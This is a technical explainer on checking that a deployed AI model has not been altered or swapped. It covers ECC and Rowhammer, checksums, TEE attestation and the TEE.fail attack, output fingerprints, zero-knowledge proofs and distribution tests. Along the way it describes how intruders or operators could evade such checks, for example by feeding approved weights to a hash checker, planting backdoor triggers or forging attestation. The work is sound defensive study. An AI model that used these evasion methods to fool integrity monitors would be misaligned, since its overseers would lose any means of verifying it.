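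The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC memory stores check bits alongside the data, apparently one byte for each 16-byte group on these cards. How ECC handles an error depends on how many bits change within a group.

| Changed bits in a group | What the card does |
|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit and carries on |
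| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it, and stops until someone resets it |
| Three or more | May "correct" the data to a wrong value without any warning |

On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC is insufficient. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards. ECC would have corrected nearly all of them, but in the small part of the memory they tested, 387 groups had two flips and two groups had three. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and the researchers also took full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on.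 The paper supports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers enable ECC.

Nvidia's August 2026 guidance still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, operators should also isolate the host's memory from the card, review who shares each card, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A hospital can remove the main opportunity for this attack by running its classifier on a card that runs no other users' programs.

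ECC also can't detect an intruder's software edit to the weights, no matter how many bits it changes. When a program writes new weights to memory in the ordinary way, the hardware computes new check bits to match.

### Checksums and known-answer tests

Periodic checksums can detect such an edit. The hospital computes a short value from the approved weights, stores it where the model program can't write, and has the server recompute it at intervals from the weights in memory. The simplest version adds up the weights in each group. This detects any single change but misses two changes that cancel out. For example, the 8-bit weights 12 and −100 add up to −88. Flipping the top bit of each turns them into −116 and 28, which also add up to −88.

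*RADAR* (2021) proposes two improvements. A secret key determines which weights to add and which to subtract, so an attacker can't tell which changes will cancel. Subtracting the second weight in the example changes the result from 112 to −144. A random key has a 50% chance of exposing the pair by adding one weight and subtracting the other, and ten independent keys have a 99.9% chance. *RADAR* also builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so changes to neighbouring weights fall into different groups.

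A SHA-256 hash is more thorough than a checksum, but slower. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* puts the hashing time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes on an ordinary processor. Reading that much data takes only about one second at a typical processor's memory speed of 100 gigabytes per second, and a tenth of a second at a GPU's 1,000 gigabytes per second. A simple checksum that runs on the GPU can therefore be much faster than a hash that runs elsewhere. *SANAI* (2026) notes that such monitors generally raise an alarm without repairing anything. The server therefore also needs a way to reload the weights from the signed file.

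In a known-answer test, the server periodically reruns scans from the approval tests and compares the new scores with the original ones. This needs no access to memory. If a change affects a fraction q of all scans, a test with k random scans detects it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A test with 20 scans has an 88% chance of detecting a change that affects a tenth of scans and an 18% chance of detecting one that affects a hundredth. It takes only as long as analyzing 20 patients' scans. A later section explains how to choose more sensitive inputs.

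The methods catch different changes, as four cases from the X-ray server show.

| Change | ECC memory | Hash of the weights in memory | 20 known-answer scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped exponent bit | Corrects it | Detects it | Almost certainly detect it |
| One flipped fraction bit | Corrects it | Detects it | Usually miss it |
| New weights with a hidden trigger | Misses it | Detects it | Miss it unless a scan contains the trigger |
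| Urgency threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.6 | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if they compare final labels and a score lies between the thresholds |

### How long a change goes unseen

Suppose the server starts a check every T minutes, and each check takes c minutes. A change that comes at a random moment waits T/2 minutes on average for the next check to start, and the alarm follows when that check ends:

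average time unseen = T/2 + c

With hourly checks that take 4 minutes each, the server detects a change after 34 minutes on average and about 64 at worst. A check already under way may catch some changes sooner. If the hospital classifies 30 scans an hour, the altered model processes an average of about 17 before the alarm. Checking every half hour reduces the average delay to 19 minutes, or about 10 scans, but the server then spends 13% of its time hashing instead of 7%.

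The server can also spread the work out by hashing a twelfth of the weights every 5 minutes. It still reads each weight once an hour, so the average wait to detect a change remains 30 minutes. But each part takes only 20 seconds to hash, and the server raises the alarm as soon as one fails.

The formula holds only if every check detects the change. If each check instead has an independent probability p of detecting it, the average becomes T(1/p − 1/2) + c. For a change that affects one scan in a hundred, an hourly test with 20 fresh scans has p = 0.18, so the change goes undetected for about five hours on average. If the hospital reuses the same 20 scans, the checks aren't independent, and the test either detects the change the first time or never does.

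A fixed timetable also helps an intruder who can put the genuine weights back before each check. The server can instead run the check at a random minute within each hour. This makes the checks hard to anticipate and raises the average wait for the next check only from 30 minutes to 35.

### Why a device can't vouch for itself

A checking program normally asks the operating system for the bytes it wants to hash. An intruder who controls the operating system can keep a copy of the approved weights and supply those bytes to the checking program, while the model program uses altered weights. The hash matches, and the log records a pass. If the known-answer scans never change, the intruder can also recognise them and return the approved scores.

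Such control can start with the memory faults described above. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack on graphics memory that can let an attacker take over the entire system, including the AI models on the card.

The hospital therefore needs an independent root of trust, a component that the operating system can't alter. This is often a security chip with its own secret key. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, h, to the chip. The chip joins h to the current value of a register, R, and hashes the two together:

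R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered operating system can't erase the hash that the previous program recorded before starting it. To check a tablet, the hospital's management server sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with R. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report. The server must then compare R with the approved value itself, because a compromised tablet could display a false pass.

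If an attacker takes over a device after start-up, R doesn't change, because the chip recorded only what the device loaded. To catch later changes to the weights, the checking program must be isolated from the operating system and read the memory directly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes this for large models, using a hardware-isolated environment that extends to the GPU, but in 2025 the hardware attestation still depended on future Intel features. A simpler measure is to restart the tablets and servers every night from verified, read-only files. This removes malicious code that exists only in memory, and the chip records new hashes to report.

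## Can a remote operator prove which model produced an answer?

Nightly restarts and security chips help with machines that the hospital owns. Suppose the hospital moves its summarising model, which has public weights, from the ward tablets to a cloud operator. The operator owns the servers, runs their operating systems and could save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. A hash computed and reported by the operator would not prove which model produced an answer.

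The operator can offer better evidence by running the model on hardware that signs a statement about the loaded software, letting someone rerun a sample of the answers, or attaching a mathematical proof to an answer.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. On servers it usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends this protection to recent ones such as the H100 and B200.

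Cai and colleagues built a service of this kind. The steps below follow their design, with a random challenge added to prevent replays.

1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and *measures* it, which means hashing the core of its operating system, its first start-up files and its start-up command.
2. A program among those files hashes the disk and compares the result with a value in the start-up command. Altering the software on the disk therefore either fails this comparison or changes the measurement.
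3. The inference program hashes the weights and checks that the hash belongs to the advertised model.
4. The inference program creates a pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the TEE.
5. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.
6. The customer verifies both signatures with the manufacturers' certificates, compares the measurement with the expected one, and checks that the encrypted connection uses the public key from the report.

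To know which measurement to expect, the customer or someone it trusts has to examine the inference program and build it from published source code. The model can stay private. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the right hash. With a closed model, customers can only confirm that the same name always goes with the same hash. That reveals changes, but it shows that the hash belongs to the model that passed the tests only if the testers published the hash with their results.

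Each step closes off a different way to cheat.

| Missing link | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signature | Invent the whole report |
| Measurement of the disk | Start the approved operating system, then run an altered inference program |
| Hash of the weights | Load a cheaper model into the approved program |
| Random challenge | Replay a report from before a change |
| Public key in the report | Show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another |
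| GPU's report | Run the model on an unprotected GPU and alter it there |

Chutes, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, says some commercial services attest the processor but leave the GPU outside the protected area, and others give customers no way to find out what the virtual machine contains. Chutes has a commercial reason to criticise its competitors, but a customer can easily test the complaint by asking an operator for the GPU's attestation report and the source code.

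Checking the reports has become easier. Intel (2026) documents a service that verifies a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs in a single procedure. A customer who uses it with an Intel processor relies on Intel both to make the processor and to check its reports.

Like a signed manifest, a report covers a setting only if the setting is in the measured files. If the inference program accepts a system prompt from the operator after start-up, the operator can still change the answers without changing the measurement. If the hospital may later have to convince an inspector, it should also ask for each summary to come with the inference program's signature over the prompt, the answer and the model's hash. Anyone can verify that signature, whereas an encrypted connection is evidence only for the party at the other end.

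### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 inside and outside the TEE. With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell from 971 tokens a second outside the TEE to 943 inside it, a loss of just under 3%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99 tokens a second, or 15%, and the first token took 71 milliseconds instead of 65.

Newer measurements of the slowdown differ. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a protected H100 machine from Google Cloud and sent it requests at a fixed rate. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the protected figure.) The first token took 21.8% and 27.8% longer, respectively. With the Qwen model, the protected server reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous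 requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity, then testing with real traffic.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that protected mode reduced the performance of a model with 229 billion weights by only about 3% on eight B200 GPUs and about 1.5% on four. With standard software settings, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for every round of tokens, protected mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode. Bundling all the instructions together reduced this to 1.04 times.

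This may explain part of the disagreement, although nobody has run the different set-ups side by side. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent repetition would be useful. They also left out the time needed to start the virtual machine and attest it. Still, even in the worst of these results, throughput fell by well under half, which a hospital might accept for confidential reports.

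### When the operator can open the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. They put a recording device between the memory modules and the rest of the computer, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repetitions and gradually work out secrets.

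The secrets included keys that make attestation reports trustworthy, from machines with fully up-to-date security. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in a TEE. According to a statement from the researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, the GPU's protection fails too, because it relies on the processor's virtual machine as its trust anchor.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, on the grounds that SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

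The vendors' position is reasonable if the danger is an outside thief, who would first have to get into a guarded data centre, but it is much less reassuring about substitution, because an operator who wants to serve a cheaper model may own the data centre. Cai and colleagues, in the later version of their study, say that TEEs give provable guarantees of a model's integrity. Since TEE.fail, those guarantees hold only if the customer also trusts whoever has physical access to the server.

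*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, therefore treats custody of the machine as needing its own proof, alongside isolation and measurement. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they are responsible for. Custody is easier to settle when the operator rents its servers. If a small company runs the hospital's model on a large cloud provider's machines, the company can't attach anything to the memory itself, so it would need the provider's help to cheat this way.

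Guarding the building doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan generation of server processors. A careful customer would therefore also check the processor's generation.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

A verifier with a copy of the reference model can test an operator's answers without special hardware. The operator must generate tokens one at a time, but the verifier already has the whole text and can compute the model's scores at every position in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of normal generation. The verifier still has to allow for rounding differences when comparing results.

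*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator send a short fingerprint with each answer. The fingerprint comes from the model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes before its scores. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token, which would take 8,192 bytes to store. TOPLOC records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding errors mainly affect small activations.

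TOPLOC then encodes the positions and values as a polynomial. Suppose the two largest activations are 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The line 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the operator sends the coefficients 2 and 1. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own run, puts their positions into the formula and compares the results with its own values. A different model would usually have its largest activations at other positions, where the formula gives unrelated numbers. With 128 points, the fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

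The verifier accepts an answer if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the fractions are close enough. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the operator ran the wrong model, at least 125 did. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no misses. But they chose the limits after studying errors from some of the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new data. In a comparison using a 13-billion-weight model, fingerprinting took 0.26 milliseconds per token and validation took 81 milliseconds.

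TOPLOC is less reliable for smaller changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect small prompt changes or light retraining to be hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues consider a single fixed limit unsuccessful at detecting quantisation.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint. It relies on the random-number seed. Many programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total:

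z_i = s_i + T × g_i

Here s_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number that depends only on the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce every g_i, so only differences in the scores can change the choice. For example, take two tokens with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, random numbers of −0.3 and 0.9, and a temperature of 1. The totals are 1.7 and 1.9, so the program picks the second token. If rounding raises the first score to 2.01 on the verifier's machine, the second token still has the higher total. If the operator returned the first token, its shortfall would be 1.9 − 1.71 = 0.19. The verifier caps the largest shortfalls, averages them all over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from honest machines.

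Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, at false alarm rates of up to 1%. Subtler changes took more text to detect, usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's working memory (its *KV cache*) was stored at 8 bits instead of 16. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 unless the verifier used the same set-up as the operator.

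Without the seed, the verifier can still measure how probable the answer's tokens are under the reference model. Detecting changes such as quantisation this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as checking with the seed. An operator can also defeat this check by adjusting other settings until the average looks normal, though the same adjustment didn't defeat Token-DiFR.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The operator and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses each activation vector from thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, with the operator on A100 GPUs and the verifier on H200s, it detected the 8-bit cache almost perfectly with 7.25 bytes per token, compared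 with 32 for TOPLOC.

Both fingerprints test whether the right model could have processed a text, not whether it wrote it. An operator could therefore write the answer with a model that needs less compute and calculate the fingerprint with the right one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this uses up the compute the operator wanted to save. That is only partly true, because processing a finished text is several times more efficient than generating it. Token-DiFR avoids this weakness because it tests the choice of every token.

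Cai and colleagues concluded that methods based on log probabilities fail because of numerical variation. The DiFR results suggest that this is too pessimistic when the verifier has the weights and the seed, because the verifier can then measure the variation and allow for it. But for a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts can run this check. Many operators would also have to let customers set the seed and reveal how their software uses it.

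At temperature 0 no seed is necessary, and anyone can test an open-weight service today. But a dishonest operator could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a different one at other temperatures. Karvonen and colleagues also have not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

### How many answers to recheck

Rerunning every answer would require a good part of the computing power that the hospital hoped to avoid buying. If it rechecks each answer with probability r, and k answers are false, the chance of catching at least one is

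1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Suppose the hospital receives 2,000 summaries a month and rechecks 1% of them, and the operator uses a cheaper model for 5%, or 100 summaries a month. The hospital has a 63% chance of catching at least one of these in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. Rechecking a summary takes a third to a fifth of the computing needed to generate it, so rechecking 1% of them takes about 1/300 to 1/500 of the original computing.

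The chance of catching one particular false summary is still 1%. Spot checks are therefore useful against an operator who cheats repeatedly to save money, but offer little protection against someone who wants to alter a single patient's summary.

The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which answers the hospital will recheck. The hospital should choose them from ordinary traffic, after it has received the answers and any fingerprints.

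The formula also assumes that a recheck always detects a false answer. If a recheck detects one with probability p, the overall chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, the overall chance after three months falls from 95% to 78%. Combining the text of several summaries makes the test more sensitive to a change that affects all of them, such as an 8-bit cache. But it weakens the evidence if the operator alters only one summary in twenty, so the hospital should also score each summary separately.

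Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. With 20 rechecks a month and a false alarm rate of 1%, the hospital has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a given month. After a first alarm, it should test more answers and ask what hardware the operator uses before it accuses anyone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The operator first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then proves this statement:

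There are weights W such that commit(W) = c and model(W, x) = y

Here c is the published commitment. If the operator picks tokens at random, the statement must also include the temperature and the seed. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU, and the method works for closed models.

A simpler technique shows how checking a result can take less computation than recalculating it. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying the tables (1 2 / 3 4) and (5 6 / 7 8) gives (19 22 / 43 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second table by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first table by that result gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 145 and the claim would fail. For tables with n rows and columns, this check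 takes about n² steps instead of the n³ of ordinary multiplication. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks of this kind and also have to keep the tables secret.

In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator runs the model, publishes a hash of each layer's output and proves separately that each layer was computed correctly. The verifier compares the commitment to the weights with the announced model and accepts the answer only if every proof passes. The hashes link the layers, so the operator can't prove a layer using an input other than the previous layer's output. Several machines can work on the proofs at once. For the small models in the study, each layer's proof was about 6.9 kilobytes.

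Producing the proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model and 2.36 seconds to verify it.

In the newest measurements, from October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, each for a text of 512 tokens. The larger model has 104 times as many weights but took only 8.3 times as long. For models of just over a billion weights, softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions inside the attention layers, took 56% to 64% of the time. The study is about proving a model's training, and its times include only the operations its proofs cover, so a complete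 proof of an answer could take longer.

This progress makes one widely repeated estimate look out of date. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B and 18 days to check it. They multiplied 986 seconds for proving and 803 seconds for checking by the number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues treat the 803 seconds as proving time, which fits the 2.36 seconds that verification took for the 7-billion-weight model. The calculation also assumes a new proof for every token, whereas *zkLLMPoT* handles 512 tokens together. Even so, two minutes or more for a short summary is too slow for routine use.

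*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme that is faster but provides less certainty. The operator commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the model so that the verifier can check the arithmetic there. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Because a path covers only a small part of the calculation, the scheme is closer to a spot check than a full proof. It also discloses some of the weights.

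Another problem with mathematical proofs is that they usually apply to an altered version of the model, not the original. Ong and colleagues point out that most systems have to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which can lower its quality and rules out the usual fast inference software. The hospital would have to test and approve the translated version, and someone would have to confirm that the published commitment belongs to it.

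For now, the hospital's best option is to verify the attestation whenever it connects and rerun a small sample of summaries on its own GPU. The two methods fail in different circumstances. An operator with a stolen attestation key can forge a report, but the key won't make a cheaper model produce the same tokens as the reference model.

| Evidence | What it requires | Whom the customer must trust | Cost |
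|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A processor and GPU with TEEs, published inference software, the hash of the approved weights | The chip makers, whoever reviewed the software, and anyone with physical access to the server | About 1% to 18% of throughput in most tests, and up to 40% with unsuitable settings |
| Recomputation | A copy of the weights, the prompts and answers, and either the seed or fingerprints | Nobody else if the customer reruns the answers itself; otherwise the verifier, who also sees the prompts | One fast pass per sampled answer, plus up to about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC fingerprints |
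| Zero-knowledge proof | A translated model and a commitment to its weights | The designers of the proof system, and whoever links the commitment to the approved model | At least 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens with 13 billion weights, in the newest measurements |

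## Can test inputs reveal that a model has been changed?

Suppose the hospital's operator offers no attestation or fingerprints, and won't let customers set the random seed. The hospital sees only the deployed model's answers, but it has a copy of the reference model. It can send *test inputs* to the deployed model and compare the answers with the reference model's. Changes are hard to detect this way because most of them leave most answers the same.

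### Finding sensitive inputs for a classifier

A classifier with no random step is easier to check because it always gives the same label for the same input. The formula for known-answer scans applies here too. If a change alters the label of each independent test input with probability s, then n inputs expose it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. s depends on the change and the inputs. If the operator has swapped the X-ray classifier for one that disagrees with it on 2% of ordinary scans, the hospital needs 149 ordinary scans for a 95% chance of seeing a different label. If it could find scans whose labels change with a probability of 0.4, it would need only six.

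| Chance that one input changes its label (s) | Inputs for a 95% chance of detection | Inputs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 10 |

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, an early study of the problem, searched for images whose scores depend as strongly as possible on the weights. They measured this dependence as

sensitivity(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

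Here f(W, x) is the list of scores that a model with weights W gives to image x. The derivative is how fast each score changes as each weight changes, and the formula sums the squares of all these rates.

A classifier with a single weight w shows which inputs this favours. Let its urgency score be 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with w = 1. An input of x = 4.6 scores 0.990 and has a sensitivity of 0.002, while an input of x = 1.5 scores 0.818 and has a sensitivity of 0.050. If someone lowers w to 0.9, the first score falls by 0.006, to 0.984, and the second falls by 0.023, to 0.794. The classifier is almost certain about the first input, so a small change in the weight barely changes that score.

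The search starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises the sensitivity. It keeps each pixel within the valid range and stops before the image looks too different from the original. He et al. computed the sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

No single image can test every weight. If a neuron outputs 0 for an image, small changes to the weights that carry its output forward don't affect the scores. He and colleagues therefore generated 100 candidate images and chose from them one at a time, always taking the image that activated the most neurons not activated by the images already chosen. In a face-recognition model, ten images selected this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

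The test compares only the top label for each image and reports a changed model if any label differs. The table shows the share of trials in which the test detected each of three kinds of change.

| Change | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in a face-recognition model | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign model that misreads "stop" signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
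| Weights cut from 32 to 8 bits in a small image classifier | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

By comparison, two ordinary images exposed the altered traffic-sign model only 10.6% of the time. For the 8-bit model, the formula for independent inputs gives a detection rate of 75% with two images, less than the 84.7% in the table. The difference is probably because the selection method picks images that test different neurons. With near-duplicate images, the formula would overestimate the detection rate.

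More detailed output also makes changes easier to detect. When the 8-bit model returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sensitive image revealed the change in every trial.

### Building test inputs without the weights

He and colleagues' search requires the weights. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, removed this requirement so that brokers and customers could also obtain test inputs. Their method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an image into a short code, z, and rebuild an image from it. It looks for the smallest change to the code, Δz, that gives the rebuilt image a different label:

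f(D(z + Δz)) ≠ f(D(z))

D is the network that rebuilds the image, and f is the classifier. The method then generates many images from codes around that point, so they lie on both sides of the boundary between two labels. Retraining or compressing the classifier tends to move the boundary and change the labels of some images. A filter discards images that look unnatural. A trusted server stores the rest and issues each set only once, so an operator can't prepare answers from an earlier test.

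Wang and colleagues also treated any changed label as a breach. They tested models altered by three kinds of hidden-trigger attack. With two inputs, they detected more than 93% of the altered models for handwritten digits, 97.9% for everyday objects and almost all for faces. With five inputs, they detected all of them. They also removed 15% to 24% of the weights from some models, which changed accuracy by less than 2%. With one input, they detected 57% of these models for a dataset with ten classes and more than 90% for a similar dataset with a hundred. A classifier with more classes has more boundaries that can move. With five inputs, they again detected every altered model.

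Despite these rates, five inputs may miss some changes. All of Wang and colleagues' altered models had gone through training that can shift many weights at once. Flipping a single fraction bit, as in the memory attacks described earlier, might not change any labels.

### False alarms and a limit on sensitivity

He and colleagues claimed that their test raises no false alarms, because a neural network always gives the same output for the same input. Real services don't quite meet this condition, because a different GPU or batch size can change the rounding. Rounding is most likely to flip the label of a test input near a decision boundary. If it flips each of six labels with a probability of 1%, an honest operator fails about 6% of tests.

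The hospital can reduce this risk by running candidate inputs on several trusted set-ups and discarding any whose label varies. This makes the test a little less sensitive, because inputs whose labels change with rounding are also likely to reveal very small changes in the weights.

Another drawback of sensitivity is that it makes test inputs distinguishable from ordinary ones. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the two differ by at least the amount of extra sensitivity, so test inputs with s = 0.4 differ from ordinary scans with s = 0.02 by at least 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

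Sensitive inputs are therefore best suited to detecting accidental changes and outside intrusions. If the hospital suspects the operator itself, it can compare the deployed classifier's labels for ordinary patients' scans with those from its own copy. At 30 scans an hour, it would collect the 149 it needs in about five hours. The operator couldn't tell which requests were tests, because every test input would also be a real request.

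### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model at a temperature above 0 can answer the same input differently each time, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. The hospital has to compare distributions of answers, which is the loosest standard of sameness.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from both models. If the models differ, two answers from the same model should, on average, resemble each other more than an answer from one resembles an answer from the other. To measure resemblance, they use a function called a kernel, k, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference model to one prompt, and let z and z′ be two answers from the deployed model. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is then

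MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. (Gao and colleagues define MMD as the squared distance, so they leave out the exponent.)

Suppose the models must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a report mentions a fracture. The reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the deployed model 70%. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the deployed model with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, whereas it would be 0 for two identical models.

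The hospital has only a sample of answers, so its estimate of MMD² will rarely be exactly 0 even if the models are identical. A permutation test shows how large the estimate can get by chance. The hospital pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original estimate, the p-value is about 0.012. A hospital that accepts a false alarm rate of 5% would conclude that the models differ.

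For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times to see how MMD² varies by chance. This takes many more answers from the reference model than a permutation test, but a permutation test can have lower *power*, the share of changed models that a test correctly flags.

They tested the method with prompts that asked a model to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. Each test used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model, and answers of up to 50 tokens. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power against quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can recognise the text later.)

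The results behind that median vary widely between models. The table shows the test's power to detect two levels of quantisation, with full 32-bit weights as the reference.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

A test that flagged models at random would reach 5%, so this test has almost no ability to detect the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B and very little ability to detect either version of Gemma-2 9B. Before relying on a pass, the hospital should quantise its own copy of the reference model and measure how often the test detects the change.

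The test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights. This matters less, because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision. Gao and colleagues counted both precisions as genuine in their audits of commercial services.

Retraining was easier to detect. After a single pass over 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change to Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A test on one subject can therefore detect a change aimed at another, but this isn't guaranteed.

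Many services return text without marking where each token begins and ends. The checker then has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. The test still detected every swap between models of different families, but it was weaker within the Llama family, with 75% power to distinguish Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of 10 made up for much of the loss, and Gao and colleagues estimated that each audit would still cost less than $5 at 2024 prices.

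### What the kernel misses

Because the kernel compares each position separately, it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose the reference model writes "no fracture" half the time and "small effusion" the other half, while the deployed model writes "no effusion" half the time and "small fracture" the other half. Both models have the same word probabilities at each position, so MMD² is 0 even though they never give the same answer. An accidental change is unlikely to preserve these probabilities so exactly, but an MMD² of 0 still doesn't prove that the models match.

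The kernel can also be too sensitive to formatting. A later study, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), found that one service left out the space at the start of every answer. This shifted each character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

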